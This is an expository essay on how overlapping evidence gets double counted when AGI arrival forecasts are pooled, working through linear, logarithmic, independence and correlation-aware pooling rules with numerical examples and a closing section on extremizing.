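# Double counting of shared evidence when pooling AGI timeline forecasts

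## What it means to count the same evidence twice

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Researchers, forecasting platforms and AI companies have published many forecasts of when such a system will arrive, and people who need a single estimate for planning combine them. But the forecasts draw on some of the same evidence. If two teams have read the same report and looked at the same chart, their two forecasts may hold barely more information than one. Anyone who combines them as if each team had separate evidence counts the report and the chart twice.

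### Arrival distributions and who publishes them

A single year makes a poor forecast because it doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. An arrival distribution gives the forecaster's probability that AGI will have arrived by each date. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts and experienced forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on the panel saw an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it does arrive by then, the experts' median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Another 20% falls between 2065 and 2100, which leaves 20% for later dates or never. The headline date of 2050 therefore assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Without that assumption, the date at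 which AGI becomes more likely than not is some years later.

Surveys and panels like these are one source of forecasts. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect predictions from anyone and publish the aggregate. People also trade on when AGI will arrive in prediction markets such as Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Research groups build explicit models of AI progress and then adjust the output using their judgment. Company leaders make public statements, which usually give a year or a phrase without a probability distribution. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) treats these leaders as forecasters alongside researchers and the public.

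Pooling forecasts makes sense because each source may contain information that the others lack, some of their errors should cancel, and an outsider seldom has good grounds for picking one and ignoring the rest. Epoch AI, a research group, pooled ten forecasts, most of them from around 2022 or earlier, and its staff weighted each by how much they trusted it. For the five based on explicit models, it averaged the probabilities and got a median of 2089. For the five based on judgment, it took the geometric mean of the odds and got a median of 2045. Later developments have made both dates outdated, but a warning that came with them still applies: the model-based pool was sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the method of combining.

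### Three ways to pool

Fix a date, and let $p_1, \dots, p_m$ be the probabilities that $m$ sources give to AGI arriving by then. The linear pool is their weighted average, with weights that sum to one:

$$p = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots + w_mp_m$$

The logarithmic pool averages log-odds instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it fails to happen, so 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Again the weights sum to one:

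$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} + \dots + w_m\ln\frac{p_m}{1-p_m}$$

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, points out that under Bayes' rule a forecaster's log-odds equal their prior log-odds, held before seeing any evidence, plus a term for the strength of the evidence. The equally weighted logarithmic pool averages the forecasters' log-odds, so it gives the opinion of an imaginary forecaster whose evidence was as strong as the average of everyone's.

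Linear and logarithmic pools can differ a lot when an expert nearly rules out a possibility. In one of Neyman's illustrations, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed and another looks under the second, and both find nothing. The linear pool gives the third bed a probability of about 50%, while the logarithmic pool gives it about 95%, which is much closer to what the two searches together imply.

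But why average the evidence at all, if each expert has brought something new? The independence pool adds it up. With $\pi$ as the prior that all the sources started from,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} - \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right)$$

One way to pool forecasts is to count the prior once and add the evidence from each source. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that this is exactly right when the sources are well calibrated, share a prior, and hold evidence that is independent given the outcome. Under those conditions, two sources at 80% that started from a prior of 50% justify a pooled forecast of 94%. If both sources hold the same evidence, the right answer is still 80%, and the extra 14 points come entirely from counting that evidence twice.

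Averaging also has a drawback when reports rest on separate evidence. Tammet and colleagues simulated a long run of bets on pairs of such reports, and the plain average achieved about a fifth less growth than the correct rule. Forecasters who suspect this problem often push the pooled figure further from the prior, which is called extremizing.

The pooling method greatly affects the result for the five judgment-based forecasts in Epoch AI's collection. They put the chance of AGI (or of AI with a comparable effect on the world) by 2030 at 12%, 29%, 28%, 15% and 24%. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 22% and the logarithmic pool 21%. The independence pool, with a prior of 10%, gives 89%. All five sources thought the event unlikely, but this pool makes it very likely because it treats each forecast's increase over 10% as separate evidence and combines the increases. That would be correct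 if the five sources had unconnected evidence, but they plainly did not, since one of the forecasters worked partly from models that others had published. The result also depends heavily on the prior. A prior of 20% gives 24%, and a prior of 50% gives about one in a thousand.

### The coin that two experts saw

Neyman gives a small example that isolates the difficulty. A coin has an unknown bias (its probability of landing heads), and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Two experts must forecast whether the coin will land heads when it is flipped tomorrow. Before seeing any evidence, both give a probability of 1/2.

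Each expert then sees one flip land heads, which makes biases towards heads more plausible than biases towards tails. The probability density of a bias $b$ changes from flat to $2b$. Both experts therefore report a 2/3 chance of heads tomorrow, which is the average of $b$ under the new density.

If they watched the same flip, there has been one head in one flip, and the right combined forecast is 2/3. If they watched different flips, there have been two heads in two flips, so the density becomes $3b^2$ and the right combined forecast is 3/4. The reports are identical in the two cases, so no formula can be right in both unless it also uses information about who saw which flip.

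The linear and logarithmic pools both return 2/3, which is right for the shared flip. The independence pool returns too high a probability for the separate flips. Each report gives odds of 2 to 1 and the prior is even, so the formula multiplies the odds to get 4 to 1, a probability of 4/5. The separate flips justify only 3 to 1, a probability of 3/4.

The independence pool overstates the evidence because the experts are forecasting tomorrow's flip, and the two flips they saw are not independent given its result. Both flips came from the same coin, so the second partly repeats the first's information about the coin's bias. If tomorrow's flip lands heads, the chance that the two earlier flips were both heads is 1/2; if it lands tails, the chance is 1/6. The pair of heads is therefore three times as likely if tomorrow's flip lands heads, but the independence pool multiplies two by two and treats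 it as four times as likely.

This is a stricter standard than most people have in mind when they call two AGI forecasts independent. Two teams could run different tests on different AI systems, share no data, and still both be learning about the same underlying pace of progress. Counting both teams' results in full would overstate the combined evidence.

### Three errors that share a name

People use "double counting" for three mistakes, which can occur separately. The first is giving shared evidence too much weight in the central estimate. The second is stating too narrow a range. The third is treating agreement between forecasts as confirmation, which people can do without pooling them.

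Suppose forecasts A and B both come from the same published report, and each has a mean arrival date of 2032 with a standard deviation of 6 years. Forecast C rests on private evidence and has a mean of 2047 with a standard deviation of 9 years. All three are bell curves, and the independence pool starts from a flat prior, so it multiplies the curves together. The logarithmic pool of whole distributions takes a weighted average of their log densities, which also yields a bell curve. The table compares weighting all three forecasts equally with treating A and B as one source.

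| Pool | A and B as two sources | A and B as one source |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | mean 2037.0, s.d. 10.0 years | mean 2039.5, s.d. 10.7 years |
| Logarithmic | mean 2034.7, s.d. 6.6 years | mean 2036.6, s.d. 7.1 years |
| Independence | mean 2034.7, s.d. 3.8 years | mean 2036.6, s.d. 5.0 years |

Counting the report twice shifts all three pools towards 2032. This shift is the error in the central estimate, and averaging doesn't prevent it, because equal weights give the report behind A and B two thirds of the total weight.

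The range is another matter. For the linear pool, with means $\mu_i$, standard deviations $\sigma_i$ and a pooled mean $\mu$, the variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_i w_i\sigma_i^2 + \sum_i w_i(\mu_i-\mu)^2$$

This follows because a variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean. Source $i$ has a mean square of $\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2$, the pool's mean square is the weighted average of those, and subtracting $\mu^2$ leaves the expression above. The first sum is the weighted average of the sources' own variances, and the second is the spread of their means. Since the second cannot be negative, the linear pool's variance is never below the weighted average of its sources' variances, however many of them are copies. The small drop from 10.7 to 10.0 years in the table occurs because A and B have narrower distributions than C, and counting them separately gives them more weight.

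*Pooling Probability Distributions and the Partial Information Decomposition* (2023) notes that multiplying distributions suits independent data that all estimate one quantity, where more data should narrow the answer. But copies of a single forecast narrow it just as fast. With ten copies of forecast A, the linear pool would keep A's standard deviation of 6 years, while the independence pool, which multiplies the distributions, would reduce it to 1.9 years.

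The linear pool can still be too wide. If A and C hold separate evidence, their combined standard deviation should be about 5 years under these assumptions, but the linear pool's is more than twice that. The linear pool avoids false precision because it never accumulates evidence, whether separate or repeated.

Readers can mistake agreement for confirmation whichever pooling formula is used. For the two experts who watched the same flip, the linear pool correctly gives 2/3. A reader may accept that number and still feel that it is better supported because two experts arrived at it. This mistake shows when new evidence arrives. If the next flip lands tails, the record is one head and one tail, and the forecast should fall to 1/2. A reader who had counted the first head twice would lower it only to 3/5. In the same way, someone can quote a sensible pooled date for AGI and still revise it far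 too slowly. A second opinion on the same evidence is worth less than a second flip, but how much it is worth is disputed, since a second expert might at least catch a slip in the first one's reasoning.

### When "AGI" means different things

All of these formulas assume that the sources are forecasting the same event, but AGI forecasters often forecast different ones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the November forecast from the research group AI Futures Project, gives dates for the group's own milestones. Metaculus has separate questions on "weakly general" AI and "general" AI.

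| Source and milestone | What would count | Forecast in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | A set of older tests, including school mathematics and an Atari game | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus, general AI | A two-hour adversarial Turing test, assembling a model car, and high scores on two benchmarks | Median November 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Beating the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every such occupation, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
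| Lifland and colleagues, Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would sooner keep only its AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI | Likely in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The two Metaculus medians are more than three years apart, on the same platform, with about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters. The forecasters may not disagree, because the questions define AGI differently and one person can consistently hold both views. A linear pool that treated both as dates for "AGI" would include the gap as a spread of means and present it as uncertainty. Figures may not be comparable even when the definition is shared. Manifold copies the second question's criteria word for word but displays an expected year, about 2036, while Metaculus displays a median,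 and a long tail of late dates pulls an expected year well past the median.

Differences in definition can also make a real disagreement look smaller than it is. The LEAP experts' median is decades later than the AI Futures Project's dates, even though LEAP sets a lower bar for raw ability, the 90th-percentile professional rather than the top expert. LEAP does add a cost limit and commercial availability, and its question depends on whether most panellists will agree that AGI exists. The panel also answered in April and May, half a year before the other forecast. These differences explain some of the gap, but they seem unlikely to explain twenty years of it.

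Some forecasts are too vague to compare with others. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, observes that the 2026 edition of the *State of AI Report*, an annual industry review, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining what would count. Tammet and colleagues show that a weighted average, or linear pool, is exactly right for combining answers to an ambiguous question when each source answers a different reading, only one reading is intended, and the weights are the probabilities of each being the intended one. A lawyer unsure which definition of AGI will apply to a contract could use a linear pool this way. The result would reflect uncertainty about what "AGI" means as well as about the technology, which hardly anyone who pools AGI forecasts intends.

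Differing definitions also hide overlap. A forecast of 2028 for automated coding and a forecast of 2050 for AGI look unrelated, so a reader has little reason to check whether they draw on the same evidence, but they may well do so. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their original model used those measurements to predict when an automated coder would arrive. LEAP asked its panel about the same measurements in the survey that asked about AGI.

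## The case for modelling the dependence between forecasters

Suppose someone pooling AGI forecasts learns that two of them rest partly on METR's measurements. The linear, logarithmic and independence pools offer only a crude way to use this fact, which is to count the two forecasts as either one source or two. The truth is usually somewhere in between, and supra-Bayesian aggregation can represent that. In this method, the pooler treats the forecasts as data, specifies how the forecasters' errors are correlated, and updates by Bayes' rule.

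### Forecasts as data

Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, set out the first theory of consulting experts that was fully consistent with the Bayesian view of probability. On this view a forecast is much like a reading from an instrument. Someone who reads a thermometer asks, in effect, how likely that reading would be at each possible temperature. The pooler asks the same about forecasts. If $T$ is the date on which AGI arrives and $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are the sources' reports, Bayes' rule gives

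$$p(T \mid x_1,\dots,x_m) \propto \pi(T)\, f(x_1,\dots,x_m \mid T)$$

Here $\pi$ is the pooler's own prior, and $f$ is the probability of hearing this particular set of reports if the true date is $T$. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) notes that the pooler must therefore form a view of what the experts will say, given the truth. For example, the pooler might need to estimate the probability that Metaculus would now show a median of 2030 and the LEAP experts a median of 2050 if AGI were going to arrive in 2035. This requires a view on how far each group tends to miss and whether they tend to miss in the same direction.

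Modelling the dependence between forecasters is demanding, but the best argument for it is that anyone who uses a simple pool and believes the result has already taken a position on dependence, whether or not they have thought about it. Morris (1977) proved that a pooler who hears one calibrated expert on a continuous quantity should multiply the expert's distribution by their own prior and rescale the result. If several experts' reports are independent given the true date, their joint probability is the product of their individual probabilities, and the pooler can multiply in each expert's distribution to get the independence pool. A weighted average of probabilities can also follow from Bayes' rule, when the pooler specifies only the average forecast they expect from each expert and imposes a certain consistency condition.

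A fixed discount for overlap doesn't work either. Neyman considers a patient who takes five tests for one disease. A false positive on one test may make a false positive on another more likely, in which case treating the two as independent would move the estimated probability of disease too far. But two of the tests might instead detect different sub-types of the disease and complement each other. The right adjustment depends on how the tests are related, and on the supra-Bayesian view the same is true of forecasts.

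### Winkler's normal model

Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, gave $f$ a form simple enough to calculate. Source $i$ reports a mean date $x_i$, which misses the true date by an error $e_i$. The errors follow a joint bell curve centred on zero, so the pooler has no reason to expect the sources to be too early rather than too late. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ holds each source's variance $\sigma_i^2$ on its diagonal and the covariances $\rho_{ij}\sigma_i\sigma_j$ elsewhere. With a flat prior and $\mathbf{1}$ for a vector of ones,

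$$p(T \mid x) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac12 (x-T\mathbf{1})^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-T\mathbf{1})\right)$$

The exponent is quadratic in $T$, so the result is another bell curve. Completing the square gives its mean and variance:

$$\text{mean} = w^\top x, \qquad w = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

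The weights sum to one and minimise the error variance of the combined forecast, which is how Bates and Granger derived them in 1969. If all the correlations are zero, each source's weight is proportional to one over its variance, and the formula reduces to the independence pool.

In the earlier example, forecasts A and B both came from one report and C rested on private evidence. Counting A and B as two independent sources gave 2034.7 with a standard deviation of 3.8 years, and counting them as one gave 2036.6 with 5.0 years. Winkler's formula reproduces the first answer when the correlation between A and B is 0 and approaches the second as the correlation rises to 1. If A and B had shared only some of their evidence, for a correlation of 0.5, the formula would give 2035.8 with 4.5 years, which no rule that only counts sources can produce.

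The same idea works for the probability that AGI arrives by a fixed date. *Tell Me Why* (2025) derives the rule for forecasters whose evidence is normally distributed on the log-odds scale, equally strong and equally correlated. With a shared prior $\pi$,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \frac{1}{1+(m-1)\rho}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}-\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right)$$

The fraction is 1 at $\rho=0$, which gives the independence pool, and $1/m$ at $\rho=1$, which gives the equally weighted logarithmic pool. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) has the same two endpoints, plus a factor that corrects for experts who are habitually over- or underconfident.

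Applied to Epoch AI's five judgment-based forecasts for 2030, which ran from 12% to 29%, and a prior of 10%, the formula gives:

| Assumed ρ | Pooled chance of AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 32% |
| 0.8 | 23% |
| 1 | 21% |

The pooled probability changes most at low correlations, so a pooler who knows only that the correlation ρ is above 0.5 has already narrowed the answer to between 21% and 32%. The prior also matters much less than it does under independence. At ρ = 0.5, priors of 10%, 20% and 50% give 32%, 21% and 10%, whereas under independence they gave results from 89% down to 0.1%. A pooler with no idea of ρ still can't narrow the answer this way, and Winkler found that the result depends strongly on the degree of dependence.

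*Aggregation of Dependent Expert Distributions in Multimodal Variational Autoencoders* (Mancisidor, Jenssen and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to neural networks that learn from several kinds of data about one object, such as a picture and its caption. Each kind of data acts as an expert, and the usual methods assume that these experts are independent, which can't be right when they all describe the same thing. In the paper's illustration, the true value is 8. One expert estimates 4 with a variance of 3, the other estimates 8 with a variance of 1, and ρ is 0.6. Multiplying the distributions as if they were independent gives an estimate of 7, which is too low, with a variance of 0.75, which is too small. Winkler's formula gives 8.1 with a variance of 1.0. The numbers were chosen to make the point, but the full system also struck a better balance between the quality of its output and the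 agreement between different kinds of data. Unlike AGI forecasters, though, Mancisidor and colleagues could try five values of ρ from 0 to 0.8 and keep the one that worked best on held-out data.

### When a later forecast makes the pooled date earlier

In that illustration the answer of 8.1 lies slightly outside the two estimates, and with stronger dependence the effect becomes hard to ignore. For two sources, Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, write the weight on the first as

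$$w_1 = \frac{\sigma_2^2-\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Suppose the first source has a median of 2030 and a standard deviation of 1 year, and the second has a median of 2036 and a standard deviation of 2 years, with ρ = 0.8. The covariance is 0.8 × 1 × 2 = 1.6. The first weight is (4 − 1.6)/(1 + 4 − 3.2) = 4/3, so the second must be −1/3. The pooled median is 4/3 × 2030 − 1/3 × 2036 = 2028, which is earlier than both sources' medians.

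This surprising result follows from the assumptions. The second source's errors are twice as large as the first's and have a correlation of 0.8 with them, so when the first is a year too late, the second is on average 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 years too late. The second source therefore tends to miss in the same direction as the first, but by more. Because the second source gives 2036 and the first gives 2030, the pooler should suspect that both are too late. The best estimate of the first source's error is a third of the gap between them, or two years, which brings 2030 back to 2028.

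The second source's weight changes from positive to negative as ρ rises past the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, here 0.5. When ρ is 0.5, a one-year error in the first source goes with a one-year error in the second, on average, so the gap between them gives no information about the first source's error and the second source should get no weight. Below 0.5, the gap suggests that the first source is too early, so the pooled date moves towards the second, while above 0.5 it moves away from the second.

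| ρ | Weight on the second source | Pooled median | Pooled standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 2031.2 | 0.89 years |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2030.0 | 1.00 years |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 2028.0 | 0.89 years |
| 0.95 | −0.75 | 2025.5 | 0.57 years |

Many people distrust this, with good reason, as the last column shows. The pooled forecast is least certain at ρ = 0.5 and becomes more certain as the sources grow more alike. At ρ = 0.8 it is exactly as certain as with independent sources. This happens because the model assumes that the pooler knows precisely how the second source exaggerates the first one's errors, and can therefore use the second to correct the first. A pooler who only suspects that two AGI forecasts have a lot in common does not know how their errors are related.

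The two reports in the example are also suspiciously far apart given their stated uncertainties. With standard deviations of 1 and 2 years and ρ = 0.8, the gap between them should have a standard deviation of 1.34 years, so a gap of six years or more would have a chance of less than one in 100,000. Anyone who saw such a gap should conclude that the stated uncertainties were wrong. *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions* (Lindley, 1983) recommended replacing bell curves with t-distributions, whose heavier tails make large gaps less improbable. But wider forecasts don't remove the negative weight, because the weights depend only on ρ and the ratio of the standard deviations. Standard deviations of 5 and 10 years also give 2028, even though a six-year gap would not be unusual with them.

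A negative weight requires the less reliable forecaster to amplify the shared error. Copying alone doesn't produce one. Radchenko and colleagues point out that if one forecaster repeats another's number with some added noise, ρ exactly equals the ratio and the copy gets a weight of zero. Amplification could happen if two teams extrapolated from the same chart and one relied on it much more heavily. This seems possible for AGI forecasts, but a pooler would need to know the teams' methods well before using a negative weight. Poolers usually set negative weights to zero, which in this example leaves the first source's forecast of 2030.

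### One common signal and ten private ones

*Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studies experts whose opinions are related because they share information, which is the kind of dependence that matters most for AGI forecasts. A simple model of this dependence gives exact figures for double counting.

Ten forecasters want to estimate $T$. They all see one common signal, $c = T + \varepsilon_0$, which might stand for a widely read chart. Each also sees one private signal, $s_i = T + \varepsilon_i$. All eleven errors are independent with variance 1, and everyone starts from a flat prior. Forecaster $i$ has two equally good signals and so reports their average:

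$$r_i = \frac{c + s_i}{2}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(r_i) = \frac{1+1}{4} = 0.5$$

Any two reports share only the common signal, which has weight 1/2 in each. Their covariance is therefore 1/4, and ρ = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

The independence pool treats the ten reports as separate evidence and divides the variance of one report by ten, which gives 0.05. The average of the ten reports is $c/2$ plus half the average private signal, so its true variance is $1/4 + 1/40 = 0.275$. Someone who saw all eleven signals would average them and get a variance of $1/11$, or about 0.091.

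| Forecast | Weight on the common signal | Stated variance | True variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecaster's report | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Independence pool of ten reports | 1/2 | 0.05 | 0.275 |
| Average of ten reports, with ρ = 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Average of all eleven signals | 1/11 | 0.091 | 0.091 |

The independence pool has the same centre as the average, so its only fault here is overconfidence. Its 90% intervals would contain the truth only about 52% of the time.

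The average has a different fault in that it gives the common signal a weight of 1/2, when one of eleven equally good signals should get 1/11. Each forecaster was right to give it half the weight given what they knew, but all ten did so, and averaging their reports leaves that weight unchanged. Winkler's formula can't fix this because all ten reports have the same variance and the same correlations, so it weights them equally. Modelling the dependence does correct the variance, from 0.05 to 0.275.

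More forecasters wouldn't help much either. For $m$ equally correlated reports with variance $\sigma^2$, the average has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(1+(m-1)\rho)}{m}$$

which falls towards $\rho\sigma^2$ and no further. In this model that limit is 0.25, so going from ten forecasters to a thousand lowers the variance only from 0.275 to just above 0.25. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed how quickly dependence can erode the value of each additional source, and a large dependent group can be worth no more than a few independent sources.

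Yes-or-no judgments have a similar floor. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models a committee of language models whose errors share one common factor. If each member is right with probability $\alpha$, the error rate of an unlimited committee that decides by majority vote is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. With members who are right 80% of the time and ρ = 0.5, a committee of any size will still be wrong about 12% of the time. For *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), researchers measured correlations on this scale for pairs of openly available language models from different families, and most fell between 0.24 and 0.85. At the lower figure an unlimited committee keeps 21% of a single member's error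 rate, and at the higher figure it keeps 90%. Different developers had built these systems, so separate authorship was clearly no guarantee of separate errors.

The pooler can do much better if the common signal is public. Doubling each report and adding up gives ten copies of $c$ plus all ten private signals. Subtracting nine copies of $c$ leaves every signal counted once:

$$\frac{c + s_1 + \dots + s_{10}}{11} = \frac{20\,\bar r - 9c}{11}$$

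where $\bar r$ is the average report. If the common chart on its own pointed to 2032 and the ten reports averaged 2036, the private signals must have averaged 2040, and the right combined date would be about 2039. The common signal has a negative weight here, and for a less mysterious reason than in the two-source example: the reports already contain it ten times over. The calculation does need everyone to have given the chart a weight of exactly one half. If they had given it only a quarter, the same two numbers would imply that the private signals averaged 2037.3, and the best combined date would be 2036.8.

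Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, used almost the same model to design panels of AI forecasters. They split each forecaster's error into a part from shared documents, with weight $s$, and a part from private documents, with weight $1-s$. The correlation between two forecasters' errors is then

$$\rho = \frac{s^2\sigma_{\text{pub}}^2}{s^2\sigma_{\text{pub}}^2+(1-s)^2\sigma_{\text{priv}}^2}$$

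In one test, researchers gave every AI forecaster the same half of the documents on each question and divided the rest among them. The forecasters then exchanged arguments and the documents they cited, and the system averaged their answers. The panel's Brier score (the mean squared error of its probabilities) was 13% better than that of the strongest rival method on 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and 18% better on 231 questions from a second benchmark. The second result is more convincing because the researchers had tuned the last step of the method on the Polymarket questions.

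When every forecaster saw every document, accuracy fell sharply. But accuracy didn't differ detectably between sharing 30%, 50% and 70% of the documents, although with equal variances the correlations would be about 0.16, 0.5 and 0.84 under the formula. Li and colleagues explain that the forecasters passed on their private documents during the discussion, so they ended up with much the same evidence whatever the initial split. The panel could therefore come close to seeing all the signals, which a pooler with only a list of AGI dates can't do.

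### Where the covariance matrix comes from

All these calculations treat the variances and correlations as known, which for ten sources means ten variances and 45 correlations. Schmittlein, Kim and Morrison (1990) stressed that Winkler's formula is optimal only when these numbers are known, whereas in practice people have to estimate them, usually from past forecasts. AGI has not yet arrived, so nobody has a record of past errors on the question, and people disagree about whether anything else can substitute for one.

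Guessing the formula's inputs is riskiest when the sources are most alike, because the result is then most sensitive to errors. Suppose two sources have medians of 2030 and 2036, standard deviations of 5 and 5.5 years, and a correlation of 0.95. The weights are 1.375 and −0.375, and the pooled median is 2027.8. If the pooler swaps the standard deviations, the weights also swap and the pooled median becomes 2038.3. If both standard deviations are 5 years, it is 2033. An error of half a year in each standard deviation can therefore move the pooled median by more than ten years, and nobody can judge the precision of an AGI forecaster to within half a year.

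According to *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, weighted averages that try to allow for accuracy and dependence tend to perform poorly in practice, and an important reason is that the estimated weights are unstable. This is a serious objection to using Winkler's weights directly on AGI forecasts. It is a weaker objection to using a rough ρ to decide how wide a pooled forecast should be, because the variance of an equally weighted average changes smoothly with ρ.

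One reply is to pull the weights towards equality. *A Bayesian Framework for Combining Valuation Estimates* (2007) describes a 1986 proposal by Clemen and Winkler, which starts from prior weights, such as equal ones, and adjusts them only as far as past data justify. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) uses a simpler version that mixes the optimal and equal weights in proportions determined by the data. In the 2030 and 2036 example, an even mixture would replace the weights of 4/3 and −1/3 with 11/12 and 1/12, giving a pooled median of 2030.5. The mixture changes nothing when equal weights are already optimal, as they are for the ten forecasters with one common signal.

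Radchenko and colleagues found that cutting negative weights off at zero usually helps, because it steadies the estimates, but that zero is an arbitrary cut-off. When they tuned the cut-off on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, they could beat equal weights by more than 10% for inflation, up to 20% for economic growth and more than 20% for unemployment. So modelling dependence can improve a pooled forecast even when the forecasters read the same news and statistics. But economists see inflation and unemployment figures repeatedly, and can learn from them which weights work. There is no such record for AGI, so a cautious pooler would stay close to equal weights.

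Equal weights have their own problem when one school of thought has published more forecasts than another. The supra-Bayesian answer is to put forecasters into groups. Hartley and French (2021), in *Bayesian Modelling of Dependence Between Experts*, handled correlation by clustering experts. Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, suggest forming the groups from the experts' written reasons, so that people who argue from the same evidence end up together. In their model each expert's median varies around a group value, and the group values vary around an overall value:

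$$M_{ig} \sim N(\mu_g, v_g), \qquad \mu_g \sim N(\mu, \tilde v)$$

Here $M_{ig}$ is the median that expert $i$ in group $g$ gives, $\mu_g$ is the group's value and $\mu$ is the overall value. The variance $v_g$ describes disagreement within a group, and $\tilde v$ describes disagreement between groups. The pooler doesn't need to know either variance, because each has a prior distribution that the forecasts update. This makes the model hierarchical, and it replaces a long list of correlations with a few quantities that the pooler can at least have an opinion about.

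Suppose eight AGI forecasters work from the same chart of AI progress and average 2031, while two work from economic growth models and average 2045. Weighting all ten equally gives 2033.8. If the forecasters are instead grouped by their evidence, and the variance within groups equals the variance between them, a group of $n$ forecasters gets a weight proportional to $1/(1+1/n)$. The eight then get 57% of the weight and the two get 43%, so the pooled date is 2037. Adding more forecasters who use the chart could never raise that group's share above 60%. Grouping therefore limits double counting without a separate correlation estimate for each pair of forecasters.

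Wilson and colleagues tried their hierarchical model on a study of erosion in embankment dams. Eleven experts (seven consultants, two utility engineers and two academics) had answered eleven questions whose true answers the organisers knew. Wilson and colleagues grouped the experts by profession because they didn't have the experts' written reasons. They scored each method by the average logarithm of the probability density it gave to the true answer, so higher is better. The hierarchical model scored −0.68, an equally weighted linear pool −1.70, and the best single expert −2.78. The hierarchical model therefore typically gave the true answer nearly three times the density that the linear pool did.

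Across 45 expert studies collected at Delft University of Technology, the model also beat equal weights and a well-known method that weights experts by past performance. The researchers did not group the experts in this larger test, so it is good evidence for hierarchical pooling but not for grouping by shared background. The evidence for grouping comes from eleven questions about dams.

Wilson and colleagues interpret the model's result as describing what the whole population of experts believes, and experts can all be wrong together. So although adding experts never drives the model's variance to zero, the result can still be falsely precise. The forecasts contain very little information about an error that everyone shares. In the model with ten forecasters and one common signal, the reports scatter around their own average with a variance of 0.25, whether the common signal is excellent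 or worthless, as long as everyone gives it half the weight. A hierarchical model can learn the size of that scatter from the reports, but the pooler has to supply the size of the common error.

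## The case for making pooled forecasts more extreme

People pooling AGI forecasts seldom know the correlations that Winkler's formula needs, so they may use a plain average instead. But if several forecasters hold separate evidence that all points the same way, they know more together than any of them knows alone, and averaging their probabilities gives a forecast no more extreme than the most extreme of theirs. Many forecasting researchers therefore average first and then extremize, moving the pooled probability further from 50% or from a prior. This corrects for giving separate evidence too little weight, which is the opposite mistake to double counting. A pooler who extremizes assumes that the forecasters' evidence is separate enough for a plain average to underweight it.

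### Why averages come out too timid

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, consider a forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance. The forecaster's evidence might point strongly towards the event, but they know there is more they haven't seen, so they move their answer towards 50%. This is sensible for one person, but if everyone in a group gives 60% and each has seen different evidence, someone who knew this could be much more confident than 60%.

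Their second reason is a matter of arithmetic. A forecaster whose ideal answer is 99% can err upwards by one point at most, but can err downwards by a great deal. Random slips therefore drag the mean towards 50%. The median escapes this effect, and the average of log-odds arguably does too, but shading for unseen evidence affects all three. Baron and colleagues correct for both with one formula:

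$$t(p) = \frac{p^a}{p^a+(1-p)^a}$$

One way to make a pooled forecast more extreme is to multiply its log-odds by a factor $a > 1$. If forecasters have shrunk their log-odds to a fraction $c$ of what the full evidence supports, setting $a = 1/c$ undoes the shrinkage.

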